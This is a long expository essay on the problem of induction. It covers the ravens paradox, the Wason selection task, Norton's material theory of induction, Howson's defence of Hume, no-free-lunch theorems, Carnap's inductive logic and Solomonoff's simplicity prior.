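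If the agent knows the number of ravens instead, the black raven supports the law but the green apple does not. These results assume that the agent treats objects alike apart from their observed properties, and that seeing a property in one object never makes it less probable in another. Afshar and Sunehag prove that when such an agent knows one of these numbers, Nicod's condition can't hold for both "all ravens are black" and its equivalent about non-black things. They find the results for the bag intuitive but accept that some readers will not. For example, someone who knows that animals of one species usually share a colour might still count the black raven as support.

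Most Bayesians who write about the paradox accept that a white shoe supports the law, but only very slightly, because non-black things vastly outnumber ravens. Peter Vranas objected that this solution also assumes that learning an object isn't black leaves the probability of the law unchanged, and that its supporters rarely defend this assumption. The solution thus relies on background beliefs too.

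Afshar and Sunehag suggest that Nicod's condition seems obvious because people confuse it with reasoning by analogy. Seeing a black raven usually makes it more probable that another bird is black if it is a raven, and it's easy to mistakenly infer from this that all ravens are probably black. In Maher's example with two objects, the analogy holds but Nicod's condition fails.

### Which cards to turn over

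The ravens paradox has a counterpart in psychology. In the 1960s, Peter Wason devised the selection task, in which people decide what evidence would test a rule. They see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

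The logically correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) report that typically fewer than 10% of people choose this pair. Most choose the A alone or the A and the 2. Choosing the 2 is like checking whether black things are ravens, which can't reveal a non-black raven, while choosing the 7 is like checking non-black things, which can.

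Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the common choices make sense if people are looking for useful evidence instead of a strict refutation. They compared two hypotheses, that the rule is true and that letters and numbers are unrelated. They valued each card by how much turning it over is expected to reduce a person's uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

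Suppose the two hypotheses are equally probable, 10% of cards have a vowel, and a card has a 20% chance of an even number if the rule is false. If the rule is true, the A has an even number on the back. There is therefore a 0.4 probability overall that the A has an odd number, which would refute the rule and leave no uncertainty. There is a 0.6 probability that it has an even number, which would raise the probability of the rule to 0.83 and leave 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is:

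1 − (0.6 × 0.65) = 0.61 bits

Von Sydow (2004), in *Structural Bayesian Models of Conditionals*, gives these expected gains for Oaksford and Chater's model:

| Card | Vowels 10%, even numbers 20% | Vowels 80%, even numbers 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| K | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Oaksford and Chater's *rarity assumption* is that people treat the two properties in a rule as uncommon unless they have reason to think otherwise. This suits most everyday rules, since few things are ravens and few are black. When both properties are rare, the 2 is slightly more useful to turn over than the 7, because the 7 would probably have a consonant on the back even if the rule were false. When both are common, the 7 is by far the best card to turn over.

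People do respond to such frequencies. *Optimal Data Selection in the Reduced Array Selection Task (RAST)* (Oaksford, Chater and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which participants chose cards from stacks of different sizes. As the second property in the rule became more common, they chose more cards without it and fewer cards with it.

### Von Sydow's knowledge-based account

Von Sydow accepted the Bayesian approach but argued that no single model fits every situation. The right model depends partly on which frequencies would be the same whether or not the rule is true. Oaksford and Chater held two frequencies constant: the share of cards with the first property, and the share of cards without it that have the second. Donald Laming complained that they had chosen these settings to fit the data, and built a deliberately odd alternative to show how arbitrary such choices could be.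 Von Sydow replied that each model, including Laming's, is correct in a situation that meets its preconditions.

His 2004 experiment tested whether people notice these preconditions. He asked 72 participants to imagine being doctors who want to know whether everyone with a certain virus has a certain symptom. They learned that the virus and the symptom were equally likely to follow this rule or to be unrelated. A nurse had 100 patient cards, with the virus result on the front and the symptom on the back. One group saw all the fronts and then, after the nurse had shuffled the cards, all the backs. Some members of this group saw that 10 patients had the virus and 20 had the symptom, while others saw that 80 had the virus and 90 had the symptom.

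Consider the doctors who saw 80 and 90. If the rule is true, all 80 infected patients have the symptom, which leaves only 10 cases of it among the 20 uninfected patients. If the virus and the symptom are unrelated, about 18 of the 20 have it. An uninfected patient without the symptom is therefore five times as probable if the rule is true. This table shows how far each kind of patient multiplies the odds on the rule, if the doctor selects the patient by virus result:

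| Patient | 10 infected, 20 with symptom | 80 infected, 90 with symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, with the symptom | 5 | 1.11 |
| Uninfected, without the symptom | 1.11 | 5 |

The infected patient with the symptom corresponds to the black raven, and the uninfected patient without the symptom corresponds to the white shoe. In the right-hand column, the shoe is much better evidence than the raven.

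A second group saw the front of every card but the backs of only the uninfected patients' cards. These doctors already knew how common the symptom was among uninfected patients, so they could learn nothing about the rule from one more such patient. This setup meets the preconditions of Oaksford and Chater's model.

Each participant then chose between the cards of an infected and an uninfected patient, and between the cards of a patient with the symptom and one without. Each condition had 12 people. In the first group, the number who chose the uninfected patient rose from 1 to 9 when the virus and symptom were common. In the second group, it stayed at 2. In both groups, more people chose the patient without the symptom when both were common, as the models predict. In a third group, set up to match Laming's model, the results showed only a weak trend in the predicted direction.

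These groups were small, and participants had to choose one card from each pair, which is easier than the original task. Still, the contrast over the uninfected patient is hard to explain unless participants used what they had seen of the cards. Three earlier experiments by von Sydow, from 2002, also kept the totals fixed, and participants chose both kinds of "negative" card more often when the properties were common.

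In his 2006 thesis, von Sydow developed this into what he called a knowledge-based account, as opposed to a universal Bayesian model. Seven of the thesis's twelve experiments tested the Bayesian part of the account by building the models' preconditions into the instructions, and the results supported it. He suggested that the account may also explain why earlier experiments had failed to support Bayesian models. If experimenters leave out these preconditions, participants may make assumptions that differ from the model's.

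Vindrola and Crupi (2022), in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, argue that all the Bayesian accounts, including those meant to defend participants' rationality, imply that Wason was right to call the common choices mistaken. Oaksford and Chater, in *Optimal data selection*, defend a revised version of their model against its competitors. This dispute over how well people choose cards doesn't affect the point that a card's value depends on what a person believes about the frequencies.

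### How much background knowledge this requires

Good's example and the card experiments strongly support the relevance reading of the broader claim, namely that whether an observation supports a hypothesis depends on the agent's other beliefs. Depending on those beliefs, the same black raven can count for or against the law that all ravens are black, and the same uninfected patient can be excellent evidence or no evidence.

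They give weaker support to the assumption reading, on which induction can't begin without some assumption about the world. Good's baby shows that a Bayesian agent with no experience still has a prior, which can determine whether a black raven counts for or against the law. Someone who rejects the Bayesian framework could reply that the need for a prior comes from the framework, not from induction itself.

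The evidence for the knowledge reading is weaker still. An agent that wrongly believed Good's story about the two worlds would revise its opinion in the same way as one that knew the story was true. The participants in the 2004 experiment knew they were not doctors and reasoned from figures they only had to suppose were true. The seven experiments in the thesis show that people's choices fit the models when they have the necessary information, but they don't show that people could learn nothing without it.

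The knowledge reading also needs an explanation of where the first knowledge comes from. Von Sydow and colleagues credit the idea of "virtuous circles" to the 2006 thesis but don't describe how they would work. The philosopher John Norton does have a detailed theory of how inductions can support one another.

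## Bismuth, wax and radium salts: Norton's case that facts license inductions

A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, but finding that a few samples of wax melt at 91°C doesn't justify the same conclusion about all wax. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, points out that both inferences have the form "some A's are B, so all A's are B", so their form can't explain why only the first is good. He argues that the difference is in the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which have no such uniformity.

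John Stuart Mill noticed the same problem in the nineteenth century. He asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general law, while in other cases a vast number of instances with no known exception hardly help. He wrote that whoever could answer this "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

Invented figures can show how facts about a subject could produce this difference. Suppose 95% of elements have one melting point and the other 5% have two, each found in half of all samples. A chemist who has melted one sample of a new element can be 95% sure that the rest will melt at the same temperature, and two more matching samples raise this to about 99%. Now suppose that only 5% of materials with loose names like "wax" have a single melting point, and the rest have two, again split evenly. Three matching samples make a single melting point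 only 17% likely, and it takes ten to pass 95%. Matching cases are even weaker evidence when exceptions are rare. If a law would have one exception in every thousand cases were it false, a thousand favourable cases multiply the odds that it is true by only 2.7. The 95% for elements and the 5% for materials like wax are base rates, though for kinds of material instead of individual claims.

### Curie's crystals

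Norton (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated*, discusses a longer example from Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue to get a few tenths of a gram of radioactive material. The last stage took thousands of crystallisations because radium chloride is hard to separate from barium chloride. In her 1903 dissertation, she briefly reported that the crystals of the two salts looked exactly alike. Her claim covered all radium chloride, though she had seen only specks of it. Ernest Rutherford repeated the claim as established fact ten years later.

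Curie's samples shared many properties that no chemist would have generalised, such as having been in Paris. Even their exact shape would have been a poor property to generalise, because the same substance can form crystals of different shapes. Table salt crystals are usually cubes, but they can be octahedra when they grow from a solution containing urea. Crystallographers spent generations looking for a description that stays the same when the shape varies, and they eventually sorted crystals into seven systems according to their axes. Table salt belongs to the cubic system, which has three equal axes at right angles, whether its crystals are cubes or octahedra.

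Around 1800, the mineralogist René Just Haüy proposed that the crystals of each substance consist of tiny blocks with one characteristic shape. If he had been right, chemists could have deduced a substance's crystal form from one good sample. They later found that some substances have several forms, as carbon does in graphite and diamond. A weaker principle survived, that each crystalline substance *generally* has one form. An argument from this principle is inductive, and its main risk is that the substance is an exception.

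Curie reduced that risk by comparing radium chloride with barium chloride. Chemists knew that similar elements often form compounds with nearly identical crystals, and radium behaves much like barium. If radium chloride had a second crystal form, barium chloride would probably have one too, and the comparison would still be true. Other researchers soon measured crystals of radium bromide and barium bromide and found the similarity they expected.

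Norton denies that probability theory explains Curie's confidence. Nobody had figures for the probabilities that a Bayesian calculation requires, and the calculation can't begin until someone has worked out that crystal systems are the right property to generalise. He accepts that a Bayesian could attach a high probability to the weakened principle, but thinks this would add only an illusion of precision. The same complaint applies to the bismuth calculation, since its figures are invented. But it shows how much a second or third sample should raise confidence, which the word "generally" doesn't specify.

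Norton also thinks that probability theory itself needs facts to license it. Norton (2006) argues in *Probability Disassembled* that the theory suits systems governed by physical chances, such as radioactive decay, and may not suit others. On this view, Bayes' rule is one more local method, to be used where the facts support it.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that two arguments can share both their form and all their evidence. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *T*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the argument for "all emeralds are green" works equally well for "all emeralds are grue". But emeralds that nobody examines before *T* would be green under the first law and blue under the second.

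Bayes' rule does not decide between the two laws either. Both make it certain that an emerald examined before *T* will be green, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of green over grue will still have those odds after a million green emeralds. The dealer had the same problem with the honest appraiser and the consistent liar, because their reports were identical.

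W. V. Quine suggested that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. Norton replies that there is no general test for natural kinds. They are often described as the kinds that support induction, but restricting induction to them would then amount to saying that induction works where it works. In practice, scientists use their current theories to identify natural kinds, so the restriction again depends on facts about the subject.

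In *Deductively Definable Logics of Induction*, Norton (2010) proves a related result about logics that calculate how strongly one statement supports another using only information about which statements entail which. If these strengths must also settle down as people divide the possibilities ever more finely, only trivial logics qualify. A useful logic needs a preferred way of dividing up the possibilities, which the entailments don't supply.

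Facts about emeralds give a reason to prefer green. Mineralogists explain an emerald's colour by its chemical composition, not by when someone first looks at it. But Goodman's trick also works on mineralogy. All the evidence gathered before *T* fits a rival theory on which this composition makes emeralds green if someone examines them before *T* and blue otherwise. Anyone who takes the rival seriously will want further facts to rule it out, and those facts will have rivals of the same kind.

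### Can the problem of induction dissolve?

Norton concludes from such cases that no rule of induction works everywhere, which he sums up in the slogan "All induction is local." Each good induction is warranted by a *material postulate*, his term for a fact about that induction's own subject.

Earlier philosophers looked for a single fact that would support every induction. Mill proposed that the course of nature is uniform, but nature is uniform in some ways and not in others, so this doesn't distinguish bismuth from wax. Bertrand Russell proposed more specific postulates, including one that ruled out action at a distance, but if all induction depended on them, it would be impossible in any universe where things acted on each other at a distance. Norton thinks every such proposal must be either too vague to use or too specific to be universal. He also thinks this explains why scientists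 seldom study rules of induction. They get better at induction by learning facts, as when Newton's theory of gravity allowed astronomers to infer the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus.

In its modern form, Hume's dilemma is about how to justify a rule of induction. Using the rule to justify itself is circular, and using a second rule means finding a third to justify the second. Wesley Salmon showed how weak self-justification is by imagining a psychic who looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works. He also described a rule that predicts the opposite of whatever has usually happened. This rule has usually failed, so by its own reasoning it will probably succeed next time.

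Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that if there are no universal rules of induction, the dilemma has nothing to apply to. We are left with giving reasons for particular claims in the ordinary way. For example, a perpetual motion machine is impossible because energy is conserved. Hermann von Helmholtz argued for the conservation of energy in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63 by going through falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries. The evidence about each came from earlier work, such as James Joule's measurements of the heat that a given amount of work produces. Norton says this series of reasons reads like a dull science textbook, and he finds nothing suspicious in it.

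Critics reply that the facts also need support, and Norton sorts their objections into three kinds. The first is that each licensing fact needs a more general one behind it, in a series with no acceptable end. The second is that induction could never start, because the first induction would need a general fact that nobody had yet learned. The third is that the chain of support eventually becomes circular.

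Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, develops the objection about starting by considering the moment just before anyone had learned anything by induction. People would have known only what they had observed, what followed from it, and perhaps some truths that need no observation. According to Norton's 2003 paper, they could learn a new fact by induction only if they already knew the fact that licensed it. But people learned all of Norton's examples of licensing facts, such as the uniformity of elements, partly by induction. The first piece of inductive knowledge would therefore have required an earlier one.

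In *For universal rules, against induction*, Worrall (2010) similarly argues that local inductions involve general principles, and that the need to justify these principles threatens to bring back the usual problems. He prefers a sophisticated version of hypothetico-deduction, in which scientists test a hypothesis by checking what follows from it.

Kelly also questions whether *all* induction is local. He gives more credence to *The Wall Street Journal* than to the *National Enquirer* because he knows it is more reliable. He says a traditional philosopher would agree, but would trace this preference to more general norms that don't depend on facts about newspapers. Kelly cites Marc Lange, who collected cases from astronomy and macroecology in which scientists with very little theory rightly generalised from what they had seen. These cases are awkward for Norton, since someone with hardly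 any theory has few known facts to draw on. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses a similar challenge by Richard Dawid, who used a thought experiment to describe inductions that seem reasonable but have no local facts to support them.

### A web with no first layer

In 2003, Norton answered the regress objection only tentatively, saying that the chains of support might end in "brute facts of experience". He later answered that scientists can start with a hypothesis that has no support yet and use it provisionally to license an induction. They must then find independent evidence for the hypothesis or give up the induction. In the finished science, support runs in every direction, from general claims to particular ones and back. It has no first layer and doesn't require an ever more general fact at each step.

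Norton compares this structure to an arch whose two sides hold each other up. His example in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference (Reply by the Author)* comes from Newton's astronomy. One claim is that the planets move in ellipses, and the other is that the sun attracts them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Given the observed positions of the planets, each claim helps to establish the other. Each also has support from elsewhere, the ellipses from Johannes Kepler's study of planetary motions and the force law from his law relating the size of a planet's orbit to the time the planet takes to complete it. This is a detailed example of the "virtuous circles" that von Sydow and colleagues mention.

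Norton accepts that some circles are harmful, either because they lead to contradictions or because they leave something undetermined. Scientists can tell from a contradiction that they have made a mistake somewhere. If no evidence could ever settle a question, he treats the answer as a convention, like the choice between metres and feet. If evidence could settle it, he expects one theory to do increasingly better than its rivals, because a theory with a slight advantage gains facts that license further inductions, and these increase its advantage.

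The philosopher Julien Tricard objects that a claim can support others only if it already has support itself, and it seems that the claims in a circle cannot all have support beforehand. Norton responds in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2025), a reply to reviewers with the same title as the book. He answers that science is full of claims that support each other harmlessly, and he trusts these examples more than the general metaphysics behind the objection. Tricard also asks how finite experience could support claims of infinite scope without some general principle, and Norton again appeals to provisional hypotheses.

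Another commentator, Raphael Scholl, wanted further assurance that the circles are harmless. Norton replied in 2026 that only checking the whole science could provide it. No individual could do that, but scientists do it collectively, because anyone who found an unsupported part could become famous by overturning the theory. He regards the long survival of a mature science as powerful evidence that it has no such part.

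That argument is an induction from past survival, so it needs its own licensing fact. It also doesn't help against a grue-like rival. Ordinary mineralogy and its rival agree about every observation before *T*, so neither can gain more support than the other before then, yet the colour of emeralds after *T* is not a matter of convention.

The example of the three coin appraisers, Ann, Ben and Cal, shows on a small scale what mutual support can do. The dealer could infer from their agreement rates that all three were either usually right or usually wrong, but needed a further assumption to tell which.

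The philosopher Elliott Sober came close to Norton's view in 1988. He held that observations support a hypothesis only in combination with a background theory, which scientists defend by citing more observations and theories. But he concluded that although Hume's argument fails, his sceptical conclusion stands because present observations alone don't give any belief about the future enough support. Norton replies that Sober was still assuming that support must come in layers.

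### Must anyone know the facts?

Norton's second answer to Kelly separates logic from knowledge. An induction is good if a fact warrants it, whether or not anyone knows that fact, but a person has to know the fact to know that the induction is good. Norton says his theory is only about logic, and he now regrets speculating about how early humans might have made their first induction.

Ruth Weintraub objects by imagining someone who has good reason to think that bismuth is not an element. It seems implausible that this person could justifiably generalise from a few samples, even though bismuth is an element. Norton agrees that the generalisation would be unjustified, but he blames the person's false beliefs rather than the logic.

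This reply protects the theory but leaves Kelly's question open, since Kelly wanted to know how people could come to *know* a first general fact. It also limits how far the theory can support the claim that all induction rests on knowledge, because the theory requires certain facts to be true but doesn't require the person making the induction to know them. A chemist who had never heard of elements could still make an induction about bismuth that is good by Norton's standard.

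### Howson's defence of Hume

Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, agrees that observations alone never justify a conclusion that goes beyond them. A sound induction also needs at least one inductive assumption, which gives some of the possibilities that fit the evidence more weight than others, such as odds of 99 to 1 for green over grue. Howson credits Hume with discovering this requirement, and considers the discovery as important as that of deductive inference.

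Unlike Norton, Howson thinks induction has a universal logic, the rules of probability, which he interprets as rules of consistency. As in deductive logic, the reasoning can be sound even if the premises are false or unjustified. Howson thinks Hume was right that no sound reasoning leads from observation alone to these premises.

Many people find this hard to believe because science is so successful. Physicists predict some quantities to many decimal places, which would seem miraculous if their theories had no truth in them. Howson calls this probably the best argument for believing in the truth of science, but he rejects it. One difficulty is that a grue-like version of physics would have made the same successful predictions up to now. Howson still thinks Hume's argument leaves open that scientific theories are true and that people are right to rely on them.

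Norton and Howson could agree about almost everything in Curie's reasoning. If someone had asked her why a few specks were enough, she could have cited a century of crystallography. If they had then asked why past measurements are evidence about crystals that nobody has grown yet, she would have needed another assumption. Norton would say that she could support it with more science, but Howson would reply that this support would need an inductive assumption too, so at least one would always remain unjustified.

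Howson has the stronger case on this point, because a web of mutually supporting claims can have a grue-like rival that fits all the same evidence. But Norton better explains why Curie needed so few crystals. She could have used Howson's rules to combine her assumptions with her samples, but she had to learn from chemistry which assumptions to make.

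## Learning with every possibility treated alike

Howson claims that every sound induction needs an inductive assumption. We can test this by considering a learner with no such assumptions, who would presumably favour no possibility over any other. Computer scientists have worked out how well such a learner would do.

Suppose a dealer sorts coins into eight kinds by whether they are heavy or light, bright or dull, and smooth-edged or milled. The coins of each kind are either all genuine (0) or all forged (1), so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds. The dealer has tested five kinds, found them all genuine, and must guess the other three. Eight of the 256 labellings fit the tests.

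| The three untested kinds | Labellings | Correct guesses if the dealer says "genuine" each time | Correct guesses if the dealer says "forged" each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two genuine | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One genuine | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| None genuine | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If all eight labellings are equally likely, both rules average 1.5 correct guesses out of three, or 50%. Any other rule, such as copying the label of the most similar tested kind, has the same average. This is because each untested kind is genuine in four of the labellings and forged in the other four, whatever the five tests found.

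In the dealer's case, the pattern of genuine coins continues unbroken in only one labelling out of eight, so a suggestion by Roger White, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not seem to help. White suggests that if induction fails only under a "very specific arrangement of things", someone who spreads their confidence evenly over all the possibilities should expect it to succeed.

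### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used similar reasoning to argue that a learner cannot generalise without a *bias*, meaning some basis besides the examples for preferring one hypothesis to another. His learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. If it starts with every possible labelling of the items, half of the remaining hypotheses label any unseen item "yes" and half label it "no", so the learner can only repeat the labels it has already seen. A bias could come from factual knowledge of the subject, but it could also be just a preference for simple hypotheses.

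Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general result, which computer scientists call the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, for any two learning algorithms, the first makes fewer mistakes on unseen cases in as many situations as the second does. This applies even to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between methods by holding back some of the data and seeing which method predicts it best. If situations are counted this way, choosing the method that predicts the held-back data worst does just as well.

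The theorem covers only unseen cases. A dealer who remembers the five tested kinds and guesses the rest would be right about 6.5 kinds out of eight on average, but that is mostly memory. The theorem also depends on how one measures error. If an untested kind is equally likely to be genuine or forged, a dealer who gives forgery a probability of *p* has this expected squared error:

0.25 + (*p* − 0.5)²

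Always answering 0.5 is therefore better than any other policy. In a working paper on the same results, Wolpert accepts that algorithms can differ under such measures, but adds that each still does only as well on average as a randomised version of itself. For example, a dealer who answers 0.8 when the evidence seems to point to forgery and 0.2 when it seems to point the other way has an expected error of 0.34, the same as a dealer who chooses between those two answers by tossing a coin.

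One objection to the theorem is that it gives every situation the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite an earlier analysis which concluded that equal weighting amounts to assuming a random universe, "in which learning is impossible". Wolpert did not claim that our universe is random. He thought that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that it suits the real distribution of situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he first has to justify the even distribution, or explain what it would mean for situations to have probabilities at all.

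A weaker result doesn't assume that every possibility is equally likely. For any rule that takes only data as its input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. The dealer who always says "genuine" fails if the three untested kinds are all forged, while one who always says "forged" succeeds. This is close to the third step of Hume's argument, that a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. The result doesn't show that the two rules are equally good.

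### Two ways to be even-handed

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also describe someone who guesses each morning whether their oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing each morning's result from the earlier ones. Every rule is right all three times in exactly one history and wrong all three times in exactly one other.

Suppose the oatmeal has been tasty ten mornings in a row. Only two sequences of eleven mornings begin this way, one ending in a tasty bowl and one in a bad one. An agent that gives equal weight to every *sequence* of mornings therefore gives the eleventh bowl a 1/2 probability of being tasty, and it would do so whatever the first ten bowls had been like.

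Another agent gives equal weight to every underlying *frequency* of tasty bowls from 0 to 1. If the frequency is *x*, the probability of *n* tasty bowls in a row is *x*ⁿ, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all frequencies. Ten in a row therefore has a probability of 1/11, and eleven in a row has a probability of 1/12. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the eleventh bowl is tasty:

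(1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12

This is the answer that Laplace's rule gives.

Both agents treat all possibilities alike, but they count different things as possibilities. One gives every frequency of tasty bowls the same probability, so it considers ten tasty bowls 252 times as probable as any particular sequence of five tasty and five bad ones. The other gives every sequence the same probability, so it is more than 99% sure that between 45% and 55% of the next 1,000 bowls will be tasty. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose own defence of induction relies on meta-induction, concluded that people who favour the prior on sequences are "strongly biased" towards an irregular world.

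According to the principle of indifference, people should give two hypotheses the same probability if they have no reason to think either more probable. Carnap argued in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) that the principle leads to contradictions and "must be abandoned". For example, someone who knows only that a pear is red, green or yellow might give red a probability of 1/3 when comparing the three colors, but 1/2 when asking only whether the pear is red.

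Carnap hoped to find better principles in the symmetries of the language that people use to describe their observations. Romeijn (2009), in *Inductive Logic and Statistics*, describes two of these: every outcome is equally probable at the start, and the order of the observations doesn't matter. Carnap's family of rules meets both conditions. With two possible outcomes, the rules take this form, where λ is a number above zero that the user chooses:

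(successes + λ/2) / (trials + λ)

| λ | Probability of another success after ten in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.917 |
| 20 | 0.667 |
| Rising without limit | approaches 0.5 |

An agent whose prior gives equal weight to every sequence never learns from experience, even though that prior has both symmetries. Learning from experience therefore doesn't follow from the symmetries alone. Romeijn says it does, and considers this a great success for Carnap because it would answer Hume. The symmetries don't single out Carnap's family of rules either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that requires W. E. Johnson's further postulate that an outcome's probability depends only on the number of trials and how often that outcome has occurred. Even then, the user still has to choose λ.

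So ignorance doesn't determine a prior. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have largely given up looking for an argument that fixes a prior without relying on experience. Many now treat priors as personal opinions or a record of background knowledge.

### Starting from simplicity

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives more weight to simple patterns instead of weighting all patterns equally. It measures simplicity by the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million 1s in a row needs only a short program, but most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves. At most one in 512 has a program shorter by ten bits or more.

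In Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit of program length roughly halves a pattern's weight, so a pattern that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. After ten tasty bowls, "tasty every morning" needs a shorter program than "tasty for ten mornings and then never again", because the second program must specify when the change happens. The agent therefore expects another tasty bowl. Solomonoff proved that if a program can compute the process behind the data, the agent's predictions come to match that process, and the expected squared gaps between them add up to a finite total even over an endless sequence.

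However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language with a one-symbol command for "tasty for ten mornings and then never again", just as Goodman invented the word "grue". An agent using that language could expect a bad bowl on the eleventh morning. The shortest programs for a pattern in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages, so enough data will outweigh the choice of language. But if the translator is 100 bits long, a pattern's weight can differ between the two languages by a factor of about 10³⁰. And for any number of observations, there is some language that would leave the agent still making bad predictions after that many.

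No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every sequence. Any program used in its place faces an objection that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can be written that always outputs the opposite of the first one's next prediction. The first program will be wrong about every digit the second produces, though a third program that copied the second would be right every time.

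A preference for simplicity could still work well in practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that the theorem has no direct bearing on how people should build learning systems, because real data are very different from an even sample of all possible data. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables. Random labels can hardly be compressed, but those in most of the collections compressed well.

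Goldblum and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks on tables of data unrelated to images, such as airline delays, by turning each column into a pixel. The networks still predicted well. Since the tables had none of the spatial structure of pictures, the researchers could attribute most of this success to the networks' general preference for simple patterns. This is good evidence against the common idea that the theorem means people must design a separate method for every problem.

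It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because researchers mostly collect data where they expect to find patterns. It also doesn't answer Hume, because concluding that tomorrow's data will be as compressible as today's requires an induction from the collections studied so far. Wolpert himself had said that some algorithms do better than others in the real world because its situations are not evenly distributed, but he denied that anyone could prove this without assumptions.

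### Most samples resemble their population

Donald Williams in 1947, and David Stove in 1986, tried to justify induction without any prior. They started from the mathematical fact that if a large population contains white and black balls in any proportion, more than 99% of the possible samples of 2,000 balls have a share of white balls within three percentage points of the population's share. They argued that any given sample therefore probably resembles its population, so if 95% of the balls in the sample are white, the population is probably between 92% and 98% white.

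Several critics object that this is valid only if every possible sample was equally likely to be drawn. Defenders reply that people don't need to know this, as long as they have no reason to suspect that the sampling favoured some balls over others. This reply is reasonable for an urn, but inductions about the future are harder to defend. Suppose the population consists of a million coins minted before today and a million that a mint will produce later. A dealer can examine only the first million. Nearly all possible samples of 2,000 contain coins from both halves, so even though most samples resemble the population, that gives little assurance about a sample with no future coins in it. The dealer has to assume that the date makes no difference, and this is the assumption Hume asked people to justify.

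The argument has a further problem even when the sampling is random. Suppose there are 1,000 urns. Half the balls are white in 999 of them, and 60% are white in the other. Someone picks an urn at random, draws 100 balls, putting each back before the next draw, and gets 65 white ones. For either kind of urn, about 96% of samples of 100 come within ten percentage points of the urn's true share of white balls. This sample is within ten points of 60% but not of 50%, so by Williams and Stove's reasoning it probably came from the unusual urn. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that it did is only about 0.05, because the prior odds were 1 to 999 and the sample is only about 57 times as probable from the unusual urn as from one of the others.

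People make this mistake when they answer 80% in the taxicab problem. A method that is usually right can still probably be wrong about a particular result, depending on what was probable beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher with versions of this objection and concludes that the argument doesn't avoid the need for a prior. An agent that gives equal weight to every sequence can agree with Williams and Stove that most samples resemble their populations, but if it draws 2,000 white balls in a row, it will conclude that this sample is one of the rare exceptions.

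### Guarantees that depend on a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every rule for drawing conclusions from data has a bias. They point out that many standard algorithms take as input both data and a *model* that states the user's assumptions. Bayes' rule, for example, gives no answer until someone supplies a prior.

Suppose the coin dealer assumes that at most one of the three features has anything to do with forgery. Only eight of the 256 labellings meet this condition: all genuine, all forged, and two for each feature. Any two of them disagree about at least four kinds of coin. Only three kinds are untested, so the five test results can fit at most one of these labellings. If the assumption is true, the dealer will get all three untested kinds right. If it is false, the dealer may discover this from the tests, because 24 of the 32 possible sets of results contradict it. But if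 the results happen to fit the assumption, seven of the eight ways to label the remaining kinds would make at least one of the dealer's guesses wrong.

Statisticians can prove similar guarantees for much larger problems. In *empirical risk minimisation*, the model is a set of hypotheses, and the algorithm chooses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. With *m* hypotheses and *n* examples, its expected error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the set by at most:

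√(ln *m* / 2*n*)

With 1,000 examples, the limit is about 0.03 for eight hypotheses and still only about 0.08 for a million. But if the coins had 20 features and the dealer allowed every possible labelling, the limit would stay above 1, and so guarantee nothing, until the dealer had examined more than 360,000 coins.

An algorithm that instead chose the hypothesis with the *most* mistakes would approach the worst hypothesis in the set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that the two algorithms are equally justified. They also explain that the guarantee can be consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because it is relative to the best hypothesis in the user's model, whereas the theorem shows that no useful model is good in every situation.

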